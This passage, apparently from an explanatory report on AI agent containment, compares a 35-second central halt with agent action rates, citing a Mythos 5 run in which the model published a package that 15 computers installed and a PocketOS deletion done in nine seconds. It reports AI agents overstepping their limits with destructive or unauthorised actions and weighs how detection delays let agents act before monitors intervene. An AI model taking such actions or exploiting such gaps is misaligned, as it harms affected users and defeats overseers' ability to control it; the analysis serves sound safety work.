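If containment fails, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. At Mythos 5's estimated average pace, an agent would complete at most about two more actions before the halt took effect. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run that Anthropic studied, and Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would make the average between 19 and 65 seconds per action.

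But one action can do a great deal. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a halt after 35 would have come too late.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or system gives the order. If detection takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, an agent working at Mythos 5's pace would take roughly 14 to 47 actions before it was detected. It would take about 140 to 470 more in the next two and a half hours.

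In the Mythos 5 run, the model took about 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and publishing it. At the same average pace, these would have taken at least seven hours, so a monitor that recognised the plan could have stopped the model long before it did any damage, even if the halt had been much slower. Stopping the model after publication would not have recalled the package. The library removed it within an hour, but by then 15 computers had installed it.
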